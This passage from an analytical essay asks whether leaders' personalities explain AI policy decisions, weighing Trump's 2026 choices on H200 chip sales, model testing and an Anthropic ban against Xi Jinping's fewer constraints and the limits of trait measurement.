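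The hardest problem is measurement, because claims about traits can be as circular as Krasner's claims about priorities. A writer who calls a president impulsive because of a sudden decision can't then use impulsiveness to explain it. *Where does the buck stop?*, a study of presidential personality, notes that researchers have mostly relied on case histories, which are detailed but idiosyncratic, or on analysis of public statements, which is more rigorous but potentially misleading. It instead used a Q-sort, in which judges rank descriptions by how well they fit a person, to profile six postwar presidents. The profiles are comparable, but knowing how a presidency turned out may influence the judges' rankings. Saunders and Jost's team avoid much of the problem by using leaders' careers, which mostly predate the decisions being explained.

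### What the AI record allows

Trump's decisions to allow sales of the H200, postpone the order on model testing and ban Anthropic probably all pass Greenstein's first test. It is much harder to tell whether they pass the second, because Biden, the obvious comparison, differed from Trump in party, beliefs about trade and choice of advisers as well as in temperament.

Of the 16 main American decisions in 2026, Trump personally made three, or five if the unclear cases count. If we treat those shares as the probability that he makes a given decision, a difference in temperament that shifts his own decisions by ten points would shift the average decision by 1.9 to 3.1 points. But the effect would be uneven, perhaps close to ten points on the Anthropic ban and close to zero on the classified threshold that determines which models the government tests. For most of the decisions Trump didn't make,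 his senior officials' leanings are probably a better guide than his.

Xi Jinping's psychology could matter more than any democratic leader's, because he faces fewer constraints. Jones and Olken's findings are a poor guide to how much more, since they found no effect among autocrats in countries with political parties, and the Communist Party runs China. Estimating the effect also requires knowing how likely Xi is to make the decision himself, which outsiders don't know.

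The public record isn't enough to identify a personality trait in any of these leaders. Trump's cancellation of the signing ceremony in May is consistent with impatience, a settled dislike of regulation or a politician's ordinary responsiveness to allies. Past conduct is more useful for forecasting than a personality profile. Anyone who remembered the ZTE case could have predicted in January 2025 that Trump would bargain over chip controls, without any theory of why he likes to bargain.
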